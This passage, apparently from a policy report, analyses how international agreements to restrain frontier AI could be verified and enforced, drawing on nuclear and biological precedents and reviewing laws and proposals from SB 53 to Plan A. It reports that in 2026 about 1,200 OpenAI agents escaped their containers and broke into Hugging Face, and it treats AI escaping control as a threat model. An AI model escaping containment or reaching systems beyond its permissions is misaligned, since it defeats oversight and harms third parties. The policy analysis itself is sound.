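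Monitoring therefore has to get faster and more expensive. In the example, after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth to either country. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, an agreement would be ruled out from the start. The problem is worse when the countries are more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Slower growth in the number of chips would help, so an agreement that limited new data centres as well as training should last longer.

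### RAND's study of rivals who expect AGI

A country's ability to detect cheating also depends on how much the rival government knows about the companies in its own country. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, includes this in a game between two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

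The game has two stages. Each state first chooses how much oversight to impose on its AI industry beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. This could include registers of computing capacity, licences, audits of data centres and reports of incidents. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither can directly see which the other has chosen.

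In the model, two states that both want restraint may be unable to agree on it if they lack domestic oversight. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't prove to anyone else that they are complying. Each state may also hesitate to build oversight because it doubts that the other will. What is feasible depends on the state that has more to lose from openness, so RAND suggests that the other state might help it with technical assistance or shared monitoring systems. In the formula, good domestic records raise r. They are less useful if the government itself is cheating, because it can leave out its own project.

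Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating. A state gains less from secret work if it expects to suffer in a disaster that the work makes more likely. Suppose the work adds a 15% chance of a disaster in which the state would lose 300. The gain B falls from 100 to 55, and the one-year programme in the table is no longer worthwhile. A government that puts the added risk at 5% still expects to gain 85 and goes ahead. Sytsma and Moon conclude that fear alone won't stop a state whose aim is to reach AGI first, and that others need to be able to detect its cheating.

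Their most worrying result is that verification deters less as states come to believe that AGI is near. In a repeated game, a cheat's main punishment is the loss of future cooperation, and with AGI close there is little future left to lose. Suppose that a state caught cheating loses 40 for every year that remains before AGI, and keep B at 100 and K at 20:

| Years until AGI | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed to deter |
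|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 20% |
| 5 | 200 | 40% |
| 2 | 80 | 100% |
| 1 | 40 | Even certain detection is not enough |

These numbers are invented, but they show why better sensors alone can't solve the problem. An agreement depends on what the states believe, so a false rumour that AGI is a year away could undermine it as effectively as a true one.

RAND's remedy is to make what a state gets after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand, and to set this up while ordinary punishments still work. For example, a treaty might give every compliant state a share of the economic benefits and exclude violators. This is sensible, but it would be hard to enforce against a violator that had reached AGI first and become stronger than everyone else.

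### What states can do about a violation

A violator's loss L comes mostly from what other states do. Exposure is the quickest and cheapest response. It can work against a government that still needs something from other states, though when South Africa's nuclear test site was exposed in 1977, the country cancelled the test but still went on to build bombs.

Sanctions take longer to organise, and even longer to have an effect. Halting chip sales would deprive a growing AI programme of the chips it needed, but would do little to one that already had its chips and was only a few months from finishing. Sanctions are therefore most useful against long programmes, and the threat of them matters more than their effect once imposed.

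A state can also respond to another's violation by leaving the agreement and restarting its own work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this could make an agreement fairly stable if verification is almost immediate, because a cheating state would have no time to build a large lead. Cheating would then be attractive only if a state could do something decisive within hours. Verification this fast is plausible for declared data centres with monitoring equipment, but detecting a violation at a hidden one could take much longer.

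The threat to restart the race also has to be credible. In Gan's example, the victim would restart because it would recover a share of control over AI worth 1.2, at an additional cost and risk worth 0.8. Gan also considers the much riskier scenario behind the model, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather let its rival cheat than restart the race, and no amount of monitoring would deter a rival that knew this. The danger that makes an agreement most valuable can therefore also weaken its most natural penalty. In this scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of the pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

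Force can work faster than sanctions if the state using it knows where the programme is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that attacks on data centres and chip factories would blur the line between economic denial and armed conflict. It also notes that a thief can carry away a single copy of a trained model, so an attack might destroy the building without destroying the model. Force can also leave observers with less information, as when Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after the bombing of its enrichment plants.

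The expectation of force may be as harmful as its use. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a simple game in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes dangers both sides share, such as AI that escapes control.

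States can also prepare for a rival's success instead of trying to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country could survive being second, its rival would gain less from a secret lead, so B would fall. Resilience would help even against undetected programmes, but it is a poor defence if the danger is an AI that nobody controls.

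### Findings that lead to nothing

All the calculations so far assume that a timely discovery leads to punishment. If states punish only a share s of the violations they discover, hiding pays if

B > K + qsL

For the four-year programme in the table, governments have to act on at least 48% of findings (s ≥ 48%) to deter hiding. If they act on only 40%, hiding is still worthwhile, even though observers find five out of six such programmes in time.

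Governments have many reasons not to act on a violation. The evidence may be doubtful, the violator may be an ally, or the punishment may hurt those who impose it. In the UN Security Council, the United States and China can each veto sanctions, including sanctions against themselves. When a violation goes unpunished, other governments also have reason to expect a smaller penalty if they commit one.

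Better proof makes punishment more likely, but it takes time. If governments spend an extra year confirming a finding, q falls from 83% to 71% for a four-year programme and from 53% to 22% for a two-year programme. For short programmes, they may have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late. A temporary shutdown during the investigation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would reduce the harm from acting early and being wrong.

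Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, which should shorten R and make punishment more likely. Daley also considers an agreement that would give states more warning without capping what they build. The United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size before it began and let monitors watch it. This could suit two countries that both expect to continue developing AI and doubt that either could keep a lead for long. A leader that expected to stay ahead permanently would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

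## When the required effort shrinks

A duty to declare large training runs is useful only while the dangerous runs are large. Better methods and cheaper equipment tend to reduce the effort needed for a given result, so a programme that observers could hardly miss today may in a few years fit into a building nobody would think to check. This is probably the main way programmes become small enough to hide, and it can happen even if nobody gets better at hiding them.

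Suppose that a dangerous capability requires a programme of size F, that M is the detection threshold, and that the required size falls by a factor of g each year. The programme shrinks to the threshold after

ln(F/M) ÷ ln(g) years

The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 150 MW, which is about 15 times the threshold of roughly 10 MW for a site that nobody hides. If the power needed for the same result falls threefold each year, it reaches 10 MW after ln(15) ÷ ln(3), or about two and a half years. The leading data centres were the size of this example in mid-2024, so at that rate a site at the threshold could match their mid-2024 results by the end of 2026.

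| Yearly fall in required power (g) | Years from 150 MW to 10 MW | Years from 1,250 MW to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The last column starts from roughly the power of the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest known site in late 2026. That is more than eight times 150 MW, but if the power required falls threefold each year, the extra size adds less than two years. Observers can also gain time by lowering M. If the smallest site they could find shrank by a third each year, the two and a half years would become almost four. To keep the capability detectable permanently, that size would have to shrink by two thirds each year.

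All this applies to a fixed capability, such as matching a particular model from 2024, but frontier programmes keep growing. The highest power capacity at a single site has been doubling every ten months, so each new frontier programme starts further above the threshold than the last. On these trends, with g at 3, a capability that first appears a year after another stays detectable for about nine months longer. Monitors can therefore keep watching the leaders while losing the ability to enforce a permanent ban on any particular capability, which is tolerable only if states mainly fear falling behind a rival.

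### Enrichment in a smaller building

Uranium enrichment is the best-documented case of a programme that shrank. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) compares it with the centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build by the 1960s (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Such a plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

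American officials anticipated this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a secret 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission. The study estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about 4 MW, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a gaseous diffusion plant, and would be difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country. The comparison somewhat overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because the small plant would have supplied only a few bombs.

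If the power required for enrichment fell a hundredfold between 1945 and 1960, it fell about 1.4-fold a year on average. At a threefold fall each year, the same reduction would take a little over four years. But most of the change in enrichment came from one simple and reliable centrifuge rather than from steady improvement. The Soviet Union developed it with the help of German and Austrian prisoners of war, one of whom, Gernot Zippe, described it to American officials in 1957. A single invention can therefore undermine a threshold that past trends suggest will be safe for a decade.

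Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal staff and technical resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. At Union Carbide, no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the machine, learn to make every part and run a cascade, the linked series of centrifuges that enrichment requires. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had three to six researchers in its first three years.

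These figures are for getting a few machines to work, which is far short of producing enough uranium for a bomb. Union Carbide's 1960 study estimated that producing that much would take about five years for a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden, six and a half for one such as Israel or Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial country with outside help. In 1964 the company raised its estimates to between eight and nine years for countries without knowledge of American work. Centrifuges thus reduced a programme's footprint much more than the time it took, so observers still had years to find one, but there was much less to look for.

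Kemp concludes that the technical barrier had gone by the 1980s and that export controls can't reliably replace it. A basic centrifuge requires no foreign assistance and no materials on the control lists. The technology has stood still while ordinary industry has caught up with it. Running a research programme is still hard, and that difficulty seems to have defeated Libya and possibly Iraq. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, mainly threats to their security and the hope of prestige. Kemp would still keep some export controls because they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

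Other specialists give the controls much more credit. Spector and Murauskaite write in *Countering Nuclear Commodity Smuggling* (2014) that virtually all nuclear programmes have relied on equipment, materials or technology from other countries, and that many people credit the controls with slowing such programmes. *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016) says that illicit purchases played a crucial role in the progress of Iran and North Korea.

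The dates when states acquired nuclear weapons are also evidence against a purely technical account. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that seven states acquired them between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and only one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which South Africa also gave up its weapons. If ease of manufacture mattered most, the pace should have risen after the 1970s. Gheorghe attributes the slowdown to the great powers, which restricted what competing suppliers could sell, and expects rivalry between these powers to make such restrictions harder in future.

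Kemp answers that most of the countries able to build a bomb don't want one. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped there. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, takes a similar view in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He suggests that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty value the mutual security it provides, and that would-be violators also fear being attacked before they finish a bomb.

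The two sides are partly answering different questions. Spector and Murauskaite describe what states bought, while Kemp asks what they could have managed without. By Jenkins's count, 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants built them without outside help, so buying is not essential. But Pakistan worked from stolen European designs and passed the technology on to Iran and North Korea. The states that caused most alarm were often in a hurry or short of engineers, and they bought from abroad. Controls can expose such states even if a patient industrial country could do without foreign suppliers. Kemp's argument is strongest as a warning about the next violator, which may have learned from how the others were exposed.

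### Pathogens and mirror bacteria

Some dangerous biological research has never had a large footprint. "Unlike nuclear weapons, it doesn't take large-scale labs," the political scientist Francis Fukuyama told Lab Manager. In the formula, F is already below M, and permitted research hides it, as it does fermenters.

Fukuyama and two Stanford colleagues, David Relman and Megan Palmer, therefore propose oversight that does not depend on detection. They want one senior American official to take charge of the risks, because agencies such as the National Institutes of Health have to both promote research and stop the dangerous part of it. They would also involve people outside the narrow group of technical experts who now judge the risks, and they want governments to cooperate so that countries do not compete in dangerous work. These measures can influence scientists who need public money and respectable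 employers, but a secret state programme or a determined individual needs neither.

Mirror bacteria are a very different case. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. Nobody has made one, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues judged that doing so was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life, but they recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

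This proposal's main strength is its timing. Only a few groups have the necessary skills, and none of them has to give up anything it already has. A bacterium copies itself, so after the first success a second actor might need only a sample. The required effort would then drop suddenly rather than steadily, and restraint among the original groups would no longer be enough.

Early restraint does not stop the required effort from falling. Adamala and colleagues would not restrict research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. As that research advances, less work will remain to build a complete mirror-image bacterium, even if everyone follows the recommendation. The proposal also has no inspectors. It relies on the few people involved knowing one another's work, which is a reasonable substitute for monitoring while the field is open and small.

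### How quickly AI training gets cheaper

In AI, the required effort falls for several reasons at once, including better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual falls of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, the range in the table above. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many different tests and found higher but broadly consistent rates.

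The average may overstate progress for a small project. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements separately and found that most had modest effects. Much of the measured gain came from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Progress for small models was therefore much slower than the average implies. This is somewhat reassuring about a violator with a few hundred chips, but less so about one with several thousand, because a run on that many modern chips would have counted as very large only a few years ago.

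Chips improve too. Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown faster than their power, which implies about 40% more computing per watt each year. Combined with a 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the power needed for a fixed result about fourfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls from 150 MW to 10 MW in just under two years. A country without access to the best chips would have to wait longer.

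Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save much more effort. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested two ways of training the same model, which had 32 billion adjustable numbers. After practising on problems with checkable answers, the model solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When it was instead trained on 800,000 examples, mostly produced by the company's far larger R1 model, it solved 73%, and the training took much less computing.

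This effect is hard to express as a yearly rate because distillation doesn't reduce the effort of reaching a capability first. Once a model has the capability, distillation can reduce the effort for everyone else with access to that model's answers. A company can restrict access by closing suspicious accounts, but not after it has published the model's weights.

### Research with fewer people

A secret project also shrinks if AI does more of its research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

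METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. AI research includes a good deal of such work, but it also involves choosing what to try next, which is harder to score.

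When a project needs fewer researchers, fewer people know its purpose. In Grimes's leak model, cutting the number of insiders from 1,254 to 100 reduces the chance of exposure within two years from 41% to 5%, even at the higher leak rate.

But a project that replaces some of its staff with AI needs more computing. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A secret project would have to provide that computing itself, because a foreign supplier could see what the project's AI agents were working on. Such a project may have few people who can explain it but more equipment for others to notice, at least until the research takes less computing.

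Faster research also reduces the warning time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR did not measure how much computing a fixed result requires. If that requirement also began to fall twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the two and a half years in the first example would become fifteen months.

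### What can replace size

Spreading training over many sites weakens any detection method that relies on the size of a single site. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to their six layers of verification. Tracking chips from the factory onwards does not depend on the location or size of the site where they end up.

How accurate a chip registry must be depends on how many chips a violator needs, and that number is falling. Suppose that a forbidden capability takes a million H100-equivalents and that a registry has lost track of 1% of the world's 20 million, or 200,000. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the missing chips will be enough after about a year and a half. The total stock has also been growing, and if it grows 2.5-fold a year while the registry still loses 1%, they will be enough in less than ten months. To keep the capability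 out of reach permanently, the registry would have to reduce its error rate 7.5-fold every year. A fixed percentage error therefore becomes less acceptable each year, although this example is a worst case, because in practice the missing chips would have many owners and a violator would have to gather them.

Another remedy is to make the capability more expensive, for example through export controls or rules on who may rent chips. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors that weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls and more actors find it worth acquiring. Keeping it from all of them may eventually take more work than the responsible governments can sustain, even if their policy never changes.

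Under the formula for shrinking effort, such a control delays each actor by ln(c) ÷ ln(g) years, where c is the factor by which it multiplies the cost and g is the factor by which costs fall each year. When costs fall threefold a year, tripling the cost delays each actor by one year, doubling it by about seven and a half months, and even a tenfold increase by only about two years.

Without controls, the number of actors who can afford the capability can rise very quickly. Suppose that five can afford it today, and that each year the cost falls to a third and the number of actors triples, to 15 after one year, 45 after two and 135 after three. If each actor has a 5% chance of trying and monitors still catch 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected rises from 2.5% today to 7%, 20% and then 49%.

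Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, such as monitoring a few suppliers. The time gained should go into controlling whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. Someone who gets a model's advice on making a pathogen still needs materials and laboratory work, which may stay scarce after the model has become cheap. This approach is a good response to misuse by small groups, but it offers less protection against a rival government, which can usually obtain the other inputs, or against an AI that escapes control.

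### The race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog provide the most detailed model of the competition between these trends, using the case of nuclear weapons. Technologies such as AI, 3D printing and precision machine tools make it easier to build a bomb in secret, while thermal satellites, software that searches trade records and similar tools make it easier to find the builder. Commercial demand improves the first group continuously, but the second improves in jumps.

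The model gives each side a score. Hiding, P, starts at 20, and detection, D, starts at 50. Hiding then follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling of 120, because even the best design software can't remove the need to produce nuclear material:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−wt))

Here t is the number of years and w is the speed of improvement, for which Allison and Herzog use three values. In the "limited" scenario, AI levels off at about the standard of a capable graduate student. Without that ceiling, the ability to hide a programme would double every three years. The doubling time is 25 months in the "disruptive" scenario and seven months in the "transformative" one.

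Detection improves in one of two ways. Ordinary upgrades add 5 points after three years and 4 after seven. A "moonshot", which is a large early investment in new sensors and analysis, adds 12 points after one year, 10 after three and another 10 after six. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap between the scores:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

The chance of detection never falls below 10%, since luck or an informant can expose even a well-hidden programme. With the moonshot, 0.6 replaces 0.4, so detection responds more sharply to the gap. Allison and Herzog assume that states worldwide begin one secret attempt every 20 years on average, or 0.05 a year. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

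In a second version, more states try once hiding has a lead of around 40 points, up to four times the normal rate. The table gives the results of both versions, along with the crossing times that follow from the formulas:

| Scenario | Detection upgrades | Hiding overtakes detection after | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years | The same if easier hiding tempts more states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
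| Limited | Ordinary | 6.3 years | 16% | 16% |
| Limited | Moonshot | 10.3 years | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | Ordinary | 4.4 years | 23% | 30% |
| Disruptive | Moonshot | 7.2 years | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative | Ordinary | 1.1 years | 33% | 76% |
| Transformative | Moonshot | 1.4 years | 32% | 59% |

The result depends mostly on when hiding overtakes detection. The chance of detection is 89% when hiding is 5 points behind and 21% when it is 5 points ahead. If attempts stay at their normal rate, we can therefore expect about 0.045 undetected attempts for each year after the crossing. In the limited scenario with ordinary upgrades, 3.7 years remain after the crossing, which gives about 0.17 undetected attempts and hence the 16% in the table.

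The moonshot does best in the limited scenario, where it adds four years before hiding overtakes detection. It appears to remove the danger there only because the overtaking happens about four months after the ten years end. In the transformative scenario it adds only about four months, although this still helps if easier hiding tempts more states, because they start trying later.

Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure thinking, and its numbers can't support a forecast. Nobody can measure P or D. The starting gap of 30 points makes detection virtually certain today, which is hard to reconcile with the history of secret programmes. The rate of attempts is based partly on four programmes that others uncovered between 1991 and 2024, so it leaves out any that nobody found. Under Allison and Herzog's formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would cut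 the risk in the fastest scenarios by only about 6%, not by half as they write.

It is also unclear which scenario is closest to the truth. The seven-month doubling time was meant as an upper bound, and METR's latest figure for software tasks is about half that. But progress in software does not directly make a nuclear programme easier to hide, since the state still has to obtain uranium. A state may also struggle to turn good advice into a working plant, just as Libya struggled to do so with good equipment.

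The advice to improve detection early still holds despite these doubts. When hiding improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. Allison and Herzog propose a joint effort by governments, inspectors and technology companies, with prizes for new tools, early trials by volunteer states and fewer delays before inspectors can use what works. If AI improves as fast as in the transformative scenario, they would put more effort into restricting the spread of the most helpful models and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

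That last remedy has an unusual advantage in the model, because halving the rate at which states try halves the expected number of undetected attempts in every scenario, however far detection has fallen behind. Kemp reaches a similar conclusion from the history of centrifuges, but admits that motives are hardest to change in states with powerful enemies and few ties to the rest of the world.

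## Rules for frontier AI, from reporting to limits

A government that only wants to know which powerful models exist can ask their developers. If it wants nobody to train such a model, it has to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Existing and proposed rules run between these two cases, roughly in this order:

| Rule | What monitors must observe | How many actors | Cost of one missed violation |
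|---|---|---|---|
| European and Californian laws | Developers' own figures and incident reports | About a dozen developers in mid-2025, and more since | One unreported model or incident |
| White House accord | Each company's safety controls | Six companies | A flaw that outsiders may discover only when it does harm |
| Mutual declaration | Every training run above an agreed size | About eleven developers in two countries | Less warning of a rival's next model |
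| International standards | National laws, plus data from cloud companies | Every country with an AI industry | A careless developer that can still buy chips |
| Rising ceiling on capabilities | Nearly all AI chips, and what new models can do | Two governments, their companies and the chip factories | A secret project that gains on the open ones |
| Near-total halt | Even small clusters, and research itself | Every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and thousands of researchers | Possibly a catastrophe that nobody can reverse |

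### Laws and pledges in force

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who warn the authorities.

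Under both laws, developers count their own FLOP, and regulators can't check the figures by satellite, so they depend on honest reporting and on employees who speak up. This is tolerable because a company gains little by hiding a model it intends to sell. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 1% of the computing cost of many frontier systems, so it would not deter anyone with a serious reason for secrecy. Europe can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but European law exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes.

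In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies proposed going further, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos argues that companies profiting from AI should not be the only ones to judge how much risk everyone else must accept.

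The American government took a lighter approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An executive order issued the same day told the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so the accord's title does not refer to superhuman AI.

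The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of the company's board should receive both sets of findings.

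Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* gives a more detailed criticism, written by someone who led a team at CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Promises that CFIUS requires from companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord, the article argues, sets out only what companies "should" do, and the one thing they "will" do is meet regularly to discuss standards. This is slightly harsh, because the accord also describes the companies as committed to the controls, though nobody could take them to court for ignoring it. Business Standard adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method,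 so two companies could pass very different audits.

The accord gives other countries no way to verify anything, because the auditors report to each company's own board. No Chinese developer signed it. Its main value for a later agreement may be that companies get used to outsiders testing their systems. The text also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

### Declaring large training runs

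Daley considers mutual declaration, under which the United States and China would each tell the other about its large training runs before starting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that arms control has often started this way. The naval powers listed their largest warships under the Washington treaty of 1922, and the START treaty of 1991 came with a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams.

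Monitors could manage the number of declarations, since Epoch AI forecasts nearly 60 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP in the late 2020s, or little more than one a week. Checking that the list was complete would be harder. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. If the operator of a site that size declared one such run in a year, that would account for only 3% of the site's capacity. Monitors would need some evidence that the other 97% had gone to customers or other permitted work.

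A commercial developer would have little reason to leave a run out of its declarations, because declaring the run would not stop it. A government with a secret military project would have a much better reason, and a rival would most want to know about that project. So declarations would probably be most informative about the least worrying work, unless monitors could also check the data centres.

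The two governments already have some contacts to build on. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that they agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. It also describes talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners about financial stability and misuse by criminals, and suggests adding loss of control to the agenda.

### Standards without foreign inspectors

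Some of the most alarming events of 2026 involved poor safety practices rather than undeclared training. That spring, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their digital containers and broke into Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Trager (2026) recounts the incident in *Foreign Affairs* and proposes an international body to set safety standards for developers.

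The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. It began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, without a treaty, and about 200 jurisdictions have now committed themselves to its standards. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, rather than inspecting banks itself, and lists the countries that fail. Banks often stop doing business in a listed country because they risk enormous fines if they mishandle a customer there.

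Under Trager's proposal, member states would write the AI standards into their own laws. The standards might require outside testing, forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision. Members would refuse to trade AI technology with countries that failed to meet the standards. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, for example, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

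Much of the monitoring would consist of reading laws, which are public. The body could also collect data from companies that supply computing power and from developers that agreed to share it. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months and that it could respond quickly to new dangers, as the Financial Action Task Force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

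Reading American or Chinese law would reveal whether companies have to report incidents, but not whether a defence ministry has exempted its own project. The threat of a trade ban would work less well on the United States and China than on other countries. China already can't buy the best chipmaking machines, so threatening to withhold them would add little, though offering to sell them might be persuasive. Few countries would cut off trade in AI with the United States. Trager still expects both countries to join, particularly if their trading partners do. The body would probably be most useful for improving ordinary commercial practice, but it could not assure either rival that the other had no secret programme.

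### A ceiling that rises

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a much more ambitious proposal. In this scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual work) would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the reasoning that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

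Under the agreement described in *Introducing Plan A*, chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the deliveries. Existing companies would keep training models in the monitored data centres, up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause when AI was at about the level of the most capable people, and use that AI to work out how to make stronger AI safe. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

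The AI Futures Project has several reasons to think that a covert project would be found or would fail:

- The largest data centres are the size of small cities, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to most of the other chips.
- Auditors in the factories would stop new chips from reaching a secret site, so the project would have to live on what it had hidden at the start.
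- A covert project would be slow. The scenario gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the open projects have roughly 100 million for AI research, or 200 times as many.
- Detection would keep improving during the agreement, through private checks of AI systems and perhaps reliable lie detectors.

Ordinary computers would be a poor substitute for the missing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that a project would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. The largest successful decentralised training run so far had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

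These are good reasons to doubt that a secret project would overtake the open ones, but weaker reasons to think it could do nothing dangerous. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of Colossus 2's capacity, it could pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Counting on lie detectors is also doubtful, since no reliable one exists. The estimate that investigators would miss only 1.5% of chips is hard to test. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had brought twice that share of the world's computing capacity into China by the end of 2025. But there were no auditors in the factories and China was not cooperating, and investigators might still find many of those chips.

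Monitors would also have to judge capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those too, but they observe that nobody can predict a model's capabilities with confidence before it exists, so they chose to limit computing.

### The draft agreement for a near-total halt

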